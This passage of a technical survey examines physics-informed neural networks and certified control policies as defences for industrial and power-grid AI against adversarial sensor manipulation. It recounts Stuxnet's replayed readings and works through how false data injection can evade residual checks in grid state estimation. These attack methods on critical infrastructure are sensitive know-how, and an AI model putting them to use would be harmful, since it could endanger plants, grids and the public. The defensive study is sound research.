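# Physics-informed neural networks and certified control policies as defences for industrial AI under adversarial perturbation

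## What is being defended, and against what?

Physics-informed neural networks and certified control policies are two methods for making neural networks in industrial plants and power grids harder to mislead. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) is trained with a penalty for outputs that break known physical equations, such as conservation of mass. A certified control policy is a rule for operating equipment, in this report often a neural network itself, with a mathematical proof that it behaves safely under stated assumptions. Both methods had other uses before security. Researchers took up PINNs mainly to solve differential equations and to learn from scarce data, and control engineers were proving stability long before plants used neural networks.

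A small, well-chosen change to a neural network's input, called an adversarial perturbation, can produce a large error in its output. In a plant, that error can open a valve. Fink, Adiego and colleagues point out in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industry, does not cover the use of neural networks in safety instrumented systems, which automatically bring a process to a safe state when something goes wrong.

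### One control loop and the networks in it

In a chemical reactor whose pressure has to stay near a fixed value, a sensor measures the pressure, a control function compares the reading with the desired value (the setpoint), and an actuator, such as a valve, moves to reduce the difference. The sensor then measures the new pressure, and the cycle repeats. *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge* (Esquivel-Vargas, Castellanos and colleagues, 2022) describes this closed loop as the basic programming pattern of industrial control. The control function usually runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, and the sensor and valve may connect to other PLCs elsewhere on the network. The control function therefore has no direct access to the pressure, only to a number in memory that is supposed to equal it.

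Fink and colleagues write the loop as three equations, which in slightly simplified form are:

- x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)): the plant's next state depends on its present state x and the control action u.
- y(t) = h(x(t)): the sensors report measurements y, which reflect only part of the state.
- u(t) = κ(r(t), y(t)): the control policy κ turns the setpoint r and the measurements into an action.

Because the readings y are incomplete and noisy, many plants and all large power grids add state estimation between the second and third equations to infer the true condition x from y.

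Neural networks do four jobs around this loop. As an estimator, a network infers x, or some parameter of the plant, from y. CERN has such a project for its radiation monitors. As a surrogate model, a network stands in for f and predicts the plant's behaviour much faster than a full physical simulation. Surrogates often run inside a digital twin, a software copy of the plant that operators keep synchronised with the real one. As an anomaly detector, a network runs beside the loop and raises an alarm when readings or commands look abnormal. As a controller, a network replaces κ. CERN has tried this on a cooling tower, with a network that imitates model predictive control, a method that plans each action by optimising over a forecast of the plant's behaviour.

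The effect of an error depends on the model's job. A controller's error reaches the valve within one cycle. An estimator's error passes into everything downstream, including a controller that is working perfectly. A surrogate's error does no harm until a person or a program acts on the forecast. A detector's error does not change the process, but it removes the warning.

### Stuxnet and the replayed readings

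The best-known attack on a control loop is Stuxnet, malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, analysed its code and found two separate attacks. The earlier and more elaborate one raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. While it ran, the malware replayed 21 seconds of recorded sensor values in a loop. These values went to the plant's own control program, and ultimately to the control-room screens and any alarm routine that used them. The control program kept running throughout, but its commands no longer affected the equipment.

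According to Langner, Stuxnet's later attack, which changed the speed of the centrifuge rotors, suspended the control program and did not use the replay. Accounts of Stuxnet often attach the replay to this attack, which he calls the most common technical misconception about the malware. It is unclear how much damage either attack did, because outsiders don't know how many controllers were infected.

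Stuxnet is a hard case for both defences. The sensor values it replayed came from the real plant in normal operation, so taken by themselves they obeyed the laws of physics. A proof about the control policy would have covered only the commands the policy issued, and those commands were not reaching the valves.

Similar attacks continue. In the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory last updated in July, seven US agencies report that intruders manipulated the data on operators' displays at American sites and altered controller logic. The intruders did not need to fool a neural network to do either. The altered logic disabled critical shutdown and alarm functions, so systems could enter unsafe conditions without alerting the operators. The affected sectors include water and energy.

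### Threat models

A threat model states what the attacker knows, what the attacker can change, and by how much. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) also specifies the attacker's goal. This matters because an attacker who wants an emergency shutdown as fast as possible will behave quite differently from one who wants to spoil the product for months. An attack is usually called white-box if the attacker knows the network completely, grey-box if the attacker knows it partly, and black-box if the attacker hardly knows it at all.

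Five kinds of change recur in the research on industrial networks:

- Small bounded changes to readings. Each reading moves a little, within a fixed limit. This is the classic adversarial perturbation, and most proofs concern it.
- Coordinated falsification. The attacker changes several readings together so that they still agree with one another. In power grids the term is false data injection, and under some conditions the falsification leaves no trace in the standard consistency checks.
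- Complete replacement of a sensor's signal, by a constant, an extreme value or a recording. Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues used constants and extremes on one sensor at a time in 748 simulations of a chemical plant, with the aim of forcing a shutdown. Their attacker had only an abstract diagram of the plant and no simulator.
- Altered commands. The readings are true, but the action that reaches the equipment is not the one the policy chose.
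- Corrupted training data or model settings. The attacker gets in before the network goes into service, or changes its parameters afterwards, and the network is then wrong on honest inputs.

A defence rarely covers more than one or two of these, and the better papers specify which. One example is *MDRC* (2026), which proposes a way to recover the true state for a traffic-signal controller. It covers corrupted and missing sensor data and explicitly excludes attacks on controller logic, model parameters, training data and actuators.

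Some attacks fit none of the five. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker by reinforcement learning (trial and error towards a numerical reward) and tested it on a liquid-mixing testbed with industrial hardware. Its main constraint was that it could delay messages but not change their contents. The attacks caused extra actuator wear, lower product quality and missed detections. Across five neural detectors, recall, the share of attacks that a detector flags, fell by 17 to 28% against a black-box attacker, by 29 to 69% against a grey-box one, and by as much as 99.95% against a white-box one. A limit on how far a reading may move therefore does not constrain an attacker who delays messages without changing them, and a robustness figure means little without a statement of how much the attacker knew.

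### How large is a small change?

The perturbation bound is the largest change that the attacker is assumed to be able to make. In image recognition, one number is enough because every pixel has the same scale. An industrial plant's measurements have different units and scales. The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant and long-standing research benchmark, has 22 continuous measurements. The list in *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) includes reactor pressure in kilopascals, reactor temperature in degrees Celsius, reactor level in per cent and flows in cubic metres per hour. A bound of 1 would mean something different for each of these. The limits on how fast an attacker can change a measurement also vary. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) set such a limit for each channel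 of this simulator, and the limits ranged from 0.053 to 275.67 units per second, a factor of about 5,200.

The remedy is to give each sensor its own allowance and divide by it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the allowances are 10 kPa for reactor pressure, 0.5 °C for temperature and 1 percentage point for level. An attacker who shifts the pressure reading by 6 kPa and the temperature reading by 0.4 °C, and leaves the level alone, has made scaled changes of 0.6, 0.8 and 0. There are three common ways to measure the size of that attack:

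| Measure | Usual symbol | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single change | L∞ norm | 0.8 |
| Total energy (square root of the sum of squares) | L2 norm | 1.0 |
| Number of sensors touched | L0 "norm" | 2 |

The choice of limit strongly affects which attacks are allowed. A limit of 1 on the largest single change lets the attacker move all 22 measurements by their full allowance at once, which gives an L2 size of √22, or about 4.7. A limit of 1 on the L2 size allows the full 10 kPa change in pressure if the attacker changes nothing else, but only about 2 kPa if the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 22 measurements. A limit on only the number of sensors allows changes of any size, so it is the natural way to describe an attack that replaces a signal completely.

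Analysts can combine the measures. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026), a study of surrogates for nuclear thermal-hydraulic systems, the attacker could change 1, 3, 5 or 10 of 102 inputs, each within one standard deviation of its normal variation. An alarm that monitors each channel separately would be unlikely to trip, but a check that compares channels might, because a combination of individually normal values can be impossible.

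A bound on how far an attacker can change each reading at each instant usually doesn't limit how long the change can last. While it lasts, the control loop adjusts the process to compensate for the false reading. If the pressure reading is always 10 kPa too low, a controller that holds the reading at its setpoint will hold the true pressure 10 kPa too high.

### Faults and chosen perturbations

Engineers have good methods for handling sensors that drift, stick or pick up noise, but an attack can do far more damage than random errors of the same size. Suppose an output is the sum of 100 scaled readings, each of which may be off by 1 in either direction. Independent random errors mostly cancel, so the sum is typically off by about 10, the square root of 100. An attacker who pushes every reading the same way shifts the sum by 100. Over small changes, neural networks often behave much like weighted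 sums, so a network that passes every test with random noise may still fail badly when an attacker chooses the errors within the same bound.

Unlike a sticking valve, an attacker can also choose to look normal. Blakely built synthetic attacks that stayed within each channel's plausible range and added them to records from the Tennessee Eastman simulator and from a real sodium test loop with 143 channels. On the real loop, a simple high-and-low limit alarm had a median detection rate of zero across the eight attacks it could in principle detect, until the attacks left the permitted range. Replayed readings were even harder to detect. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 0.1%, about three a day, the best detector in each of four families, both neural and classical, flagged almost none of them on either process.

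### Tested robustness and certificates

Those detection rates come from tests, which can only show resistance to the attacks that were tried. Blakely says that none of the attacks adapted to the detectors. An attacker who could query a detector and adjust would presumably evade it more often.

Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, define the worst case as the altered input x′ that changes the network's output most while staying within a distance ε of the original input x. An attack algorithm searches for this x′ but may miss it, so the damage it finds is a lower limit on the damage possible. Adversarial training, in which a network is trained on such attacks, often reduces the damage found, but the result is still only a lower limit. A defence can therefore look stronger than it is, as happened with defensive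 distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. It was originally proposed as a universal defence, but Schott and colleagues note that it still leaves models open to effective attacks.

To certify a network in the formulation that Fink and colleagues use, one chooses a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that every input in X gives an output in Y. Many verifiers compute a region that is certain to contain all the possible outputs for X but is usually somewhat too big. If the region lies inside Y, the property holds for every input in X, including those produced by attacks nobody has thought of. If it does not, the network may be unsafe, or the region may just be too big.

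A certificate covers only what its specification states. A proof for pressure changes up to 10 kPa does not cover a change of 11 kPa. Most tools take the input set X to be a small neighbourhood of one operating point and verify a property of a single pass through the network. "The temperature must never go above 60 °C" is much harder to prove, because it concerns every future step of the closed loop, in which each action changes the next reading. Proving it requires a model of the plant as well as of the network.

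Physics-informed training trains a network to respect physical equations. This is claimed to reduce the network's errors when readings are false and to make physically impossible readings easier to notice. A certified control policy is claimed to keep the combined system of plant and controller within a stated safe region under every perturbation inside a stated bound, if the proof's assumptions hold.

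## How is physics built into a neural network?

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to make one number, the loss, as small as possible. In ordinary training, the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from known correct answers. In a physics-informed neural network (PINN), the loss also measures how badly the outputs violate a physical equation. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis introduced the name in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)* (2017), and their 2019 article in the *Journal of Computational Physics* became the standard reference. Researchers had been solving differential equations with neural networks since the 1990s, but by 2017 common software could compute the necessary derivatives automatically.

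### A cooling tank

Take a tank of hot liquid in a room at 20 °C. Its temperature T follows Newton's law of cooling:

dT/dt = −k (T − 20)

Let k be 0.0693 per minute, so that the gap to room temperature halves every ten minutes. A tank that starts at 80 °C is then at 50 °C after ten minutes and at 35 °C after twenty. A network takes the time t as input and outputs a predicted temperature T̂(t). The physics residual is whatever is left over when the prediction goes into the equation:

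r(t) = dT̂/dt + k (T̂ − 20)

If the prediction obeys the law, r is zero at every moment.

Suppose the only temperature readings from a cooling tank are 80 °C at minute 0 and 50 °C at minute 10, and the network predicts a straight line between them. The line fits both readings but falls by 3 °C every minute, whereas a real tank cools quickly at first and then more slowly.

| Minute | Predicted temperature (°C) | Predicted slope (°C/min) | Slope under the law (°C/min) | Residual |
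|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | −3.00 | −4.16 | +1.16 |
| 5 | 65 | −3.00 | −3.12 | +0.12 |
| 10 | 50 | −3.00 | −2.08 | −0.92 |

The true temperature at minute 5 is 62.4 °C, so the line is 2.6 °C too high. The data error is zero because the line matches both readings, but the mean squared residual over the three moments is 0.73. Training that includes the residual will therefore bend the line towards the true curve.

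The full loss is a weighted sum:

L = λ_d L_data + λ_r L_residual + λ_b L_boundary + λ_i L_initial

- L_data is the mean squared difference between predictions and readings.
- L_residual is the mean of r² over a set of collocation points, which are moments or places that the designer picks. They need no measurements, so there can be thousands of them.
- L_boundary covers the edges of the physical region, such as a pipe wall at a fixed temperature. The tank has a single temperature throughout and does not need this term.
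- L_initial covers the starting state, here T̂(0) = 80.

The network needs a temperature reading or an initial condition as well as the equation, because the equation alone does not identify which tank the network is modelling. A tank that stays at 20 °C forever also has a residual of zero.

The weights λ are hard to choose. Raissi and colleagues added the terms with equal weight. But expressing the tank's residual in degrees per hour instead of per minute makes its square 3,600 times larger, so training will fit the equation at the expense of the readings, although nothing physical has changed. Some newer methods adjust the weights during training.

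### Where the derivatives come from

The residual contains dT̂/dt, the derivative of the network's output with respect to its input. A network is a chain of simple operations, each with a known derivative, so the chain rule gives the derivative of the whole. For a network with a single neuron,

T̂(t) = a·tanh(wt + c) + b

and the derivative is a·w·(1 − tanh²(wt + c)). Automatic differentiation is software that does this bookkeeping for networks of any size. The answer is exact up to rounding, and it is itself a formula in the network's weights, here a, w and c. The software can therefore differentiate again to find out how to change the weights so that the residual shrinks.

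Equations with second derivatives work the same way if the neurons are smooth. ReLU, a very common neuron function, consists of two straight pieces, so its second and higher derivatives are zero. *On the convergence of PINNs* (Doumèche, Biau and Boyer, 2023) gives this as a reason to prefer tanh.

*Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Power Systems* (Misyris, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) applied the method to power grids. The equation, which contains a second derivative, describes how a generator's rotor angle swings after a disturbance. With 40 data points and 8,000 collocation points, the network predicted the angle with an error of about 1.3%. It computed the angle at a chosen instant up to 87 times faster than a conventional solver, which has to work forward from the start.

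### The power-flow version

The input to these networks is mainly time. A state estimator for a grid takes measurements as its input, and after training it has to give a good answer for every new set of readings. In *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (2026), Falas, Asprou and colleagues use the measured power injections, meaning the net active power P and reactive power Q that enter the grid at each bus (a node of the network). The outputs are the voltage magnitude V̂ and voltage angle θ̂ at each bus, together with cleaned-up injections P̂ and Q̂. The AC power-flow equations then give the injections that those voltages would produce:

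- P_i(inj) = Σ_j V̂_i V̂_j [G_ij cos(θ̂_i − θ̂_j) + B_ij sin(θ̂_i − θ̂_j)]
- Q_i(inj) = Σ_j V̂_i V̂_j [G_ij sin(θ̂_i − θ̂_j) − B_ij cos(θ̂_i − θ̂_j)]

G and B are constants that describe the lines between buses. The physics loss compares P̂ and Q̂ with these recomputed injections. There is also a data loss, which compares V̂ and θ̂ with the correct values in the training set. The equations contain no time derivatives, so computing the residual takes only arithmetic.

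For two buses joined by a lossless line with B = 10, both at the standard voltage of 1 and with angles 0.1 radians apart, the recomputed active injection is 10 × sin(0.1), or 0.998. If the network also outputs P̂ = 0.8, the residual is about −0.2. Both numbers come from the network's outputs, not from the meter reading. Falas and colleagues chose to leave the reading out of the comparison because readings are noisy and matching them directly would be circular. As a result, a network can have a residual of zero even when its output exactly matches a false meter reading.

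An earlier design has a weaker physics term. In *Robust Power System State Estimation using Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025), Falas, Asprou and colleagues multiply the estimated voltages by the admittance matrix, a table of the grid's electrical connections, to get currents. They do the same with the true voltages and penalise the difference between the two sets of currents. Because both sets come from the same matrix, the penalty is the voltage error reweighted by the layout of the grid. Nobody can compute it for new readings, because that requires the true voltages. Both designs are called "physics-informed", so it is worth checking what a given network's physics term compares.

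### Soft penalties and hard constraints

A penalty in the loss is a soft constraint. Unlike a hard constraint, which holds for every output, it lets training accept small violations of the physics for a better fit to the data. *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2026) points out that such a penalty does not guarantee the constraint everywhere, "neither during training nor inference" (inference is the network's use after training).

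A hard constraint can be built into the network's architecture. If the predicted tank temperature has the form T̂(t) = 80 + t·N(t), where N is the network, it starts at 80 °C whatever the weights are. Similar constructions can enforce conservation laws. *Guaranteeing Conservation of Integrals with Projection in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) mentions networks that can only produce divergence-free fields, in which as much flows into any small region as flows out.

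The alternative is projection, a last step that moves the network's output to the nearest point that satisfies the equations. For linear equations Ax = 0, this means multiplying the output x by the matrix

P = I − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A

which is the layer that *Hard Constraint Projection in a Physics Informed Neural Network* (2026) places after the trainable part. Suppose a pipe splits in two and a network estimates a flow of 10 going in and flows of 6 and 5 coming out. One unit too much is leaving. Here A = (1, −1, −1), and projection changes the estimates to 10.33, 5.67 and 4.67, which balance.

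If the true flows were 10, 6 and 4, and a false reading pushed the last estimate up to 5, projection would reduce the total error (the L2 norm) modestly, from 1 to 0.82, and spread it over all three estimates. If the attacker instead moved the estimates to 11, 7 and 4, they would already balance, so projection would change nothing.

Hard constraints have technical limits too. The 2026 projection layer satisfies a discretised version of the equations, in which differences between grid points replace derivatives, so small violations of the original equations can remain. The power-flow equations are nonlinear, so the matrix above does not work for them. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) handles nonlinear equations by repeating Newton steps inside the network, but the constraint holds only once those steps converge.

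### The argument for physics as a defence

Raissi and colleagues described physical knowledge as a way to shrink the set of possible solutions, for instance by discarding every flow that fails to conserve mass. The security argument is that if fewer outputs are possible, an attacker has fewer wrong outputs to aim for. In their 2025 paper, Falas and colleagues suggest that physical laws offer a way to protect estimators against attacks that violate those laws. Their 2026 paper adds a practical reason, which is that a conservation law can be applied without examples of attacks. Genuine attacks are rare, unsafe to stage on a working grid, and too varied in place, strength and intent for any training set to cover. The same paper warns that physics "does not provide robustness automatically", because the loss terms can be badly balanced.

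In *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a conservation law limits an attacker who has compromised some of Melbourne's pedestrian counters. The law is that people who walk into a junction must walk out again, apart from a limited number who enter or leave at doors and stations. The attacker knew the whole model and tried to distort the estimated flows as much as possible without setting off an alarm. The law cut the worst distortion found by 54% when one counter was compromised, but by only 19% when a third of them were.

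The share of possible attack directions that the conservation law can remove hardly changed, from 41.0% with one compromised counter to 40.9% with twenty, so the number of equations is a poor guide to how much damage they prevent. Pedestrian traffic is also very different from a chemical plant, and only 1.18% of the walkable street segments had a counter. More importantly, this system used the conservation law in its alarm as well as in its training, so the 54% cannot be attributed to physics-informed training alone.

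With a soft penalty alone, nothing checks the equation after training. The deployed network is a fixed function from readings to estimates, so false readings can make it output voltages and injections that are inconsistent with each other. An operator can compute the residual for each new estimate and raise an alarm when it is large, or add a projection step, but both are extra components that must be designed and tested.

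### Between the sampled points

Even in training, the penalty applies only at the collocation points. Doumèche and colleagues proved that a network can satisfy the equation almost exactly at those points and still violate it badly elsewhere. Their example is an object slowed by friction, whose equation, m·u″ + γ·u′ = 0, involves only the first and second derivatives of its position u. A staircase-shaped curve can be flat at every collocation point, where both derivatives are then zero, and jump between them to pass through the readings. Sufficiently wide networks can approximate such a staircase arbitrarily closely. Their training loss then approaches zero while the residual averaged over the whole interval grows without limit, however many collocation points there are. An extra penalty on large weights discourages the jumps. Doumèche and colleagues also proved that, with a suitable choice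 of this penalty, the problem disappears as the number of points grows.

This also happens in practice. In *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, Andersen and Matsubara (2026) trained a network on a simple equation for a wave moving at constant speed. The loss fell at the training points but stayed high at 10,000 random test points, and the network output zero over most of the region. Like the tank that is always at 20 °C, zero satisfies the equation but is the wrong solution. On another wave equation, earlier work had succeeded with 10,201 collocation points. Andersen and Matsubara's network, with 144, failed until they added a penalty on how sharply the residual varies. Earlier work had attributed such failures to limited numerical precision. Their 144-point network failed even at double precision, which supports their view that the cause is overfitting, although they accept that precision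 is the main difficulty for some equations.

Checking the residual at points not used in training takes little compute and would have caught these failures, but it would not reveal that the equation itself is wrong, which is the subject of *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026).

For a grid estimator, the training snapshots serve as the collocation points. Falas and colleagues trained theirs on 14,822 snapshots of a 118-bus test grid, each with 236 inputs, so the snapshots sample a 236-dimensional space very sparsely. Normal operation occupies only a small part of that space, but an attacker can use inputs outside it.

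### Sensitivity to the input

For security, the most serious gap is that a small residual does not limit how strongly the output reacts to changes in the input. In *StablePDENet*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested networks that map a whole input profile, such as the initial temperature along a rod, to the solution of the equation. They trained the baseline network on the physics loss alone. They then altered the inputs by up to 0.05 at each point, on a scale where typical initial temperatures are around 1, and measured the error against the correct solution for the altered input. The error rose from 1.2% to 54% on the heat equation, and from 6.6% to 791% on the Poisson equation, which gives, for example, the steady temperature of a heated rod.

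The equation itself is less sensitive than the network. In that Poisson test, changing the source by at most 0.05 everywhere moves the true solution by at most 0.05/8, or about 0.006. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2026) describes the same mismatch in learned models of this type, where a physics solver gives nearly the same answer for the altered input but the network's answer diverges. In the Poisson case, this is probably because the training inputs were smooth curves, while the attack could be jagged. Solving the equation averages out jagged changes, but the training loss was never evaluated on any.

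Huang and colleagues reduced the problem by searching for damaging inputs during training and penalising the resulting change in the residual. Under attack, their network's error on the heat equation rose only from 2.3% to 2.7%. However, its error on unaltered inputs was about twice the baseline's, and the attack had been built against the baseline network, so one aimed at the new network would probably do more damage. They did not try to minimise the network's sensitivity, because it should match that of the true system, and some physical systems, such as those near resonance, react strongly to small changes. A small residual guarantees a bound on the error only under further assumptions about the equation.

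This experiment partly supports the claim about attack data. The physics residual guided the search for damaging inputs, so the search needed no recorded attacks or correct solutions. But the improvement came from training on simulated attacks, and the physics loss alone had left the network highly vulnerable.

An attacker may also know the equations. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) reports that known relationships between measurements gave significant resistance to attacks that ignored them, but that the paper's own attacks, which were built to satisfy those relationships, still succeeded.

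## Can false readings obey the laws of physics?

An attacker who knows a plant's equations can often construct false readings that satisfy them. Power grids are the clearest case because their operators have checked meter readings against physical equations since the 1970s.

### Three meters and two unknowns

Take a grid with three buses joined in a triangle. In the DC power-flow model, a linear approximation that engineers use because the full AC equations are slow to solve, the power on a line is proportional to the difference between the voltage angles at its two ends. Let bus 3 have angle zero and every line a constant of 1. The state then consists of the angles x₁ and x₂ at the other two buses. Meter 1 measures the flow from bus 1 to bus 3, which is x₁. Meter 2 measures the flow from bus 2 to bus 3, which is x₂. Meter 3 measures the flow from bus 1 to bus 2, which is x₁ − x₂. With the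 readings in a vector z and the noise in a vector e, this is

z = Hx + e, where H = [1 0; 0 1; 1 −1]

and semicolons separate the rows. Apart from noise, true readings satisfy z₁ = z₂ + z₃, the same equation as for the split pipe in the previous section.

The operator estimates the state by least squares, which means choosing the x̂ whose implied readings Hx̂ lie closest to z:

x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz

For this grid, x̂₁ = (2z₁ + z₂ + z₃)/3 and x̂₂ = (z₁ + 2z₂ − z₃)/3. (Real estimators also give more weight to more accurate meters.) The measurement residual is z − Hx̂, and its L2 norm here is |z₁ − z₂ − z₃|/√3. An alarm sounds if the norm exceeds a threshold τ, which the operator sets just high enough that noise alone rarely triggers the alarm.

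| Case | Readings | Estimated state | Residual norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0 |
| Reading 1 raised by 0.1 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.367, 0.133 | 0.058 |
| Readings 1 and 3 raised by 0.1 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.1 | 0 |

The readings in the last row are exactly what working meters would give if x₁ were 0.4, so no calculation on those three numbers can reveal the attack.

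Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved this for any grid in the DC model. The attacker picks an error c for the estimated state and adds a = Hc to the readings. Then:

- the new estimate is (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(z + Hc) = x̂ + c
- the new residual is z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The false readings leave the residual unchanged, even with measurement noise, so they pass the check if the original readings did. The attacker can make the error c as large as they like. According to Liu and colleagues, all the methods existing at the time for detecting bad measurements in the DC model relied on this residual, including those designed for several related errors at once.

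### How many meters the attack takes

The attacker has to change every meter for which Hc is not zero. In the triangle, that means at least two meters, and any two will do. The number is still small on a large grid, because each bus connects to only a few others and so H is mostly zeros. Liu and colleagues searched for attacks on standard test grids of 9 to 300 buses and found one on each grid that needed only four meters. The largest grid has 1,122 meters, and the search took about 0.11 seconds on an ordinary PC. Shifting one particular angle by a chosen amount required changing at most 27 meters on that grid.

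The attacker has to compromise the right meters, though. When Liu and colleagues picked the compromised meters at random, the attacker needed 30 to 70% of all meters for a reasonable chance of success. An attack is certain to exist only once the attacker controls more than m − n meters, where m is the number of meters and n the number of state variables. For the 300-bus grid, m − n is 822.

### What the attacker has to know

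To compute Hc, the attacker needs H, which depends on which lines are in service and on their electrical properties. Maintenance and breakdowns change H frequently, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Liu and colleagues therefore concluded that their attacks were not an immediate threat to real grids.

In the triangle, suppose the attacker adds 0.1 to readings 1 and 3, but the constant of the line between buses 1 and 2 is really 0.8. The correct change to reading 3 would have been 0.08. The residual is 0.013, less than a quarter of what changing reading 1 alone produces, and may well be too small to distinguish from noise. If that line is out of service, the attacker has reported a flow on a dead line, and the residual is 0.1. In general, the residual grows with both the attacker's error about H and the size of the shift, so an attacker with a rough model can still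 make small changes with little risk of detection.

In the full AC equations, the readings are a nonlinear function h of the state, and the attacker must add a change a that satisfies h(x) + a = h(x + c). Unlike Hc, this change depends on the present state x. On the two-bus line from the previous section, the power is 10·sin(θ), where θ is the angle between the ends. Making θ look 0.1 radians larger takes an extra 0.99 units of reported power if the true angle is 0.1, but only 0.85 if it is 0.5. The linear rule gives 1.00 in both cases. It is nearly right when the line is lightly loaded but noticeably wrong when it is heavily loaded, and other meters could then expose the difference. This is why AC checks can easily catch attacks built on the DC model, as Jin, Lavaei and Johansson (2018) point out in *Power Grid AC-Based State Estimation*.

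Jin and colleagues then constructed attacks for the AC equations directly. Their attacker knows the grid's layout and sees all the readings, so the attacker can first estimate the true state and then solve an optimisation problem for a false one that requires altering few readings. A convex approximation of this problem, which standard software solves efficiently, was good enough, although the exact problem is very hard and engineers had often taken that difficulty as protection. On a 30-bus grid with 222 readings, the attack made normal voltages look like a sag, which might prompt operators to take harmful corrective action. The residuals were about 0.001, far below the alarm threshold. A robust estimator that discounts outliers also failed, because none of the readings disagreed with the rest.

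The AC equations give the defender some help. Hug and Giampapa (2012), in *Vulnerability Assessment of AC State Estimation With Respect to False Data Injection*, developed a graph-based method for finding how many readings, and which ones, an attacker must change to stay hidden. Buses with neither generators nor loads are one of the strengths they identify, because the operator knows without any meter that no power enters or leaves the grid there. If a false voltage at a neighbouring bus would imply otherwise, the attacker must also falsify the voltage at the empty bus, and so must change more meter readings.

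Falas and colleagues test their 118-bus estimator against attacks that meet such conditions. The attacker works inside one connected zone, keeps the power crossing the zone's boundary almost unchanged, and keeps residuals within 95% of the largest seen in normal operation. In a fully consistent attack, the false state solves the power-flow equations, so a PINN that outputs it has a physics residual of zero.

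### How many false sensors can be corrected?

Researchers in secure state estimation restrict the assumed attacker only in how many sensors it controls, and study when the estimator can still recover the true state exactly.

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) shows that, in a linear system without noise, any q false sensors can be corrected if and only if every two different states would give different readings at more than 2q sensors. Suppose instead that states A and B differ at only 2q sensors. The plant is in state A, and the attacker changes q of those sensors to the values they would have in state B. Then q sensors fit only A, q fit only B, and the rest fit both. Exactly q sensors are false under either explanation, so there is no way to tell from the readings which state is the true one.

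In the triangle, some pairs of states differ at only two meters, so not even one false meter is correctable. The readings 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 are clearly inconsistent, but there are three ways to explain them:

- Meter 1 is false and the state is (0.3, 0.1).
- Meter 2 is false and the state is (0.4, 0.2).
- Meter 3 is false and the state is (0.4, 0.1).

A system can detect more false sensors than it can correct. *Linear system security* (Tang, Kuijper and colleagues, 2017) defines a security index δ, the smallest number of sensors that an undetectable attack must falsify. Any attack on fewer than δ sensors is detectable, and any on fewer than δ/2 is correctable. The triangle has δ = 2, so it can detect one false sensor but correct none. A system with seven sensors and δ = 5 can detect any four false sensors but correct only two. The index plays the same role as minimum distance in error-correcting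 codes, which determines how many wrong symbols a receiver can repair.

Suppose the operator adds a fourth meter for the total power leaving the grid at bus 3, which is x₁ + x₂. Any two different states now give different readings on at least three meters. With true readings of 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, an attacker who raises the first to 0.4 achieves nothing, because (0.3, 0.1) is the only state that fits three of the four meters. According to Shoukry and Tabuada's *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013), a system has enough redundancy to correct s false sensors only if the sensors left after removing any 2s still determine the state. Recovery is therefore impossible once half the sensors are false.

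Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all linear systems reach the maximum, just under half of the sensors, if the estimator can use a long enough series of readings. But "almost all" refers to matrices with arbitrary entries, and a power grid's matrix is mostly zeros. Just under half of the 300-bus grid's 1,122 meters would be 560, but because an undetectable attack on four meters exists, a single snapshot of that grid can guarantee the correction of at most one false meter. The guarantee depends on how many sensors respond to each possible difference in the state, so a large total does not help if most of the sensors are too far away to respond.

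Observing for longer can help, because two states that give the same sensor reading now may give different readings later. The benefit stops after n time steps, where n is the number of state variables. *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015) proves the same maximum when the set of attacked sensors changes over time, so an attacker gains nothing by switching between sensors. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) extends the approach to falsified commands, where the maximum number of compromised components also depends on the system.

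Reaching these limits can also take a lot of computation, because finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the data is NP-hard in general, and the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of sensors. Fawzi and colleagues therefore propose minimising the total size of the discrepancies instead of their number, which is much faster but sometimes weaker. On the triangle with four meters, suppose the fourth reads 0.6 instead of 0.4. The true state leaves one discrepancy of 0.2, while the state (0.4, 0.2) leaves two of 0.1. The totals are equal, so the faster method cannot distinguish the two states, although minimising the number of discrepancies would identify the false meter.

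This affects controllers as well as estimators. Fawzi and colleagues show that for linear systems, if a control policy can stabilise the plant despite sensor attacks, then an estimator can also recover the state despite those attacks. A better control policy therefore cannot make up for missing redundancy.

### Replayed readings

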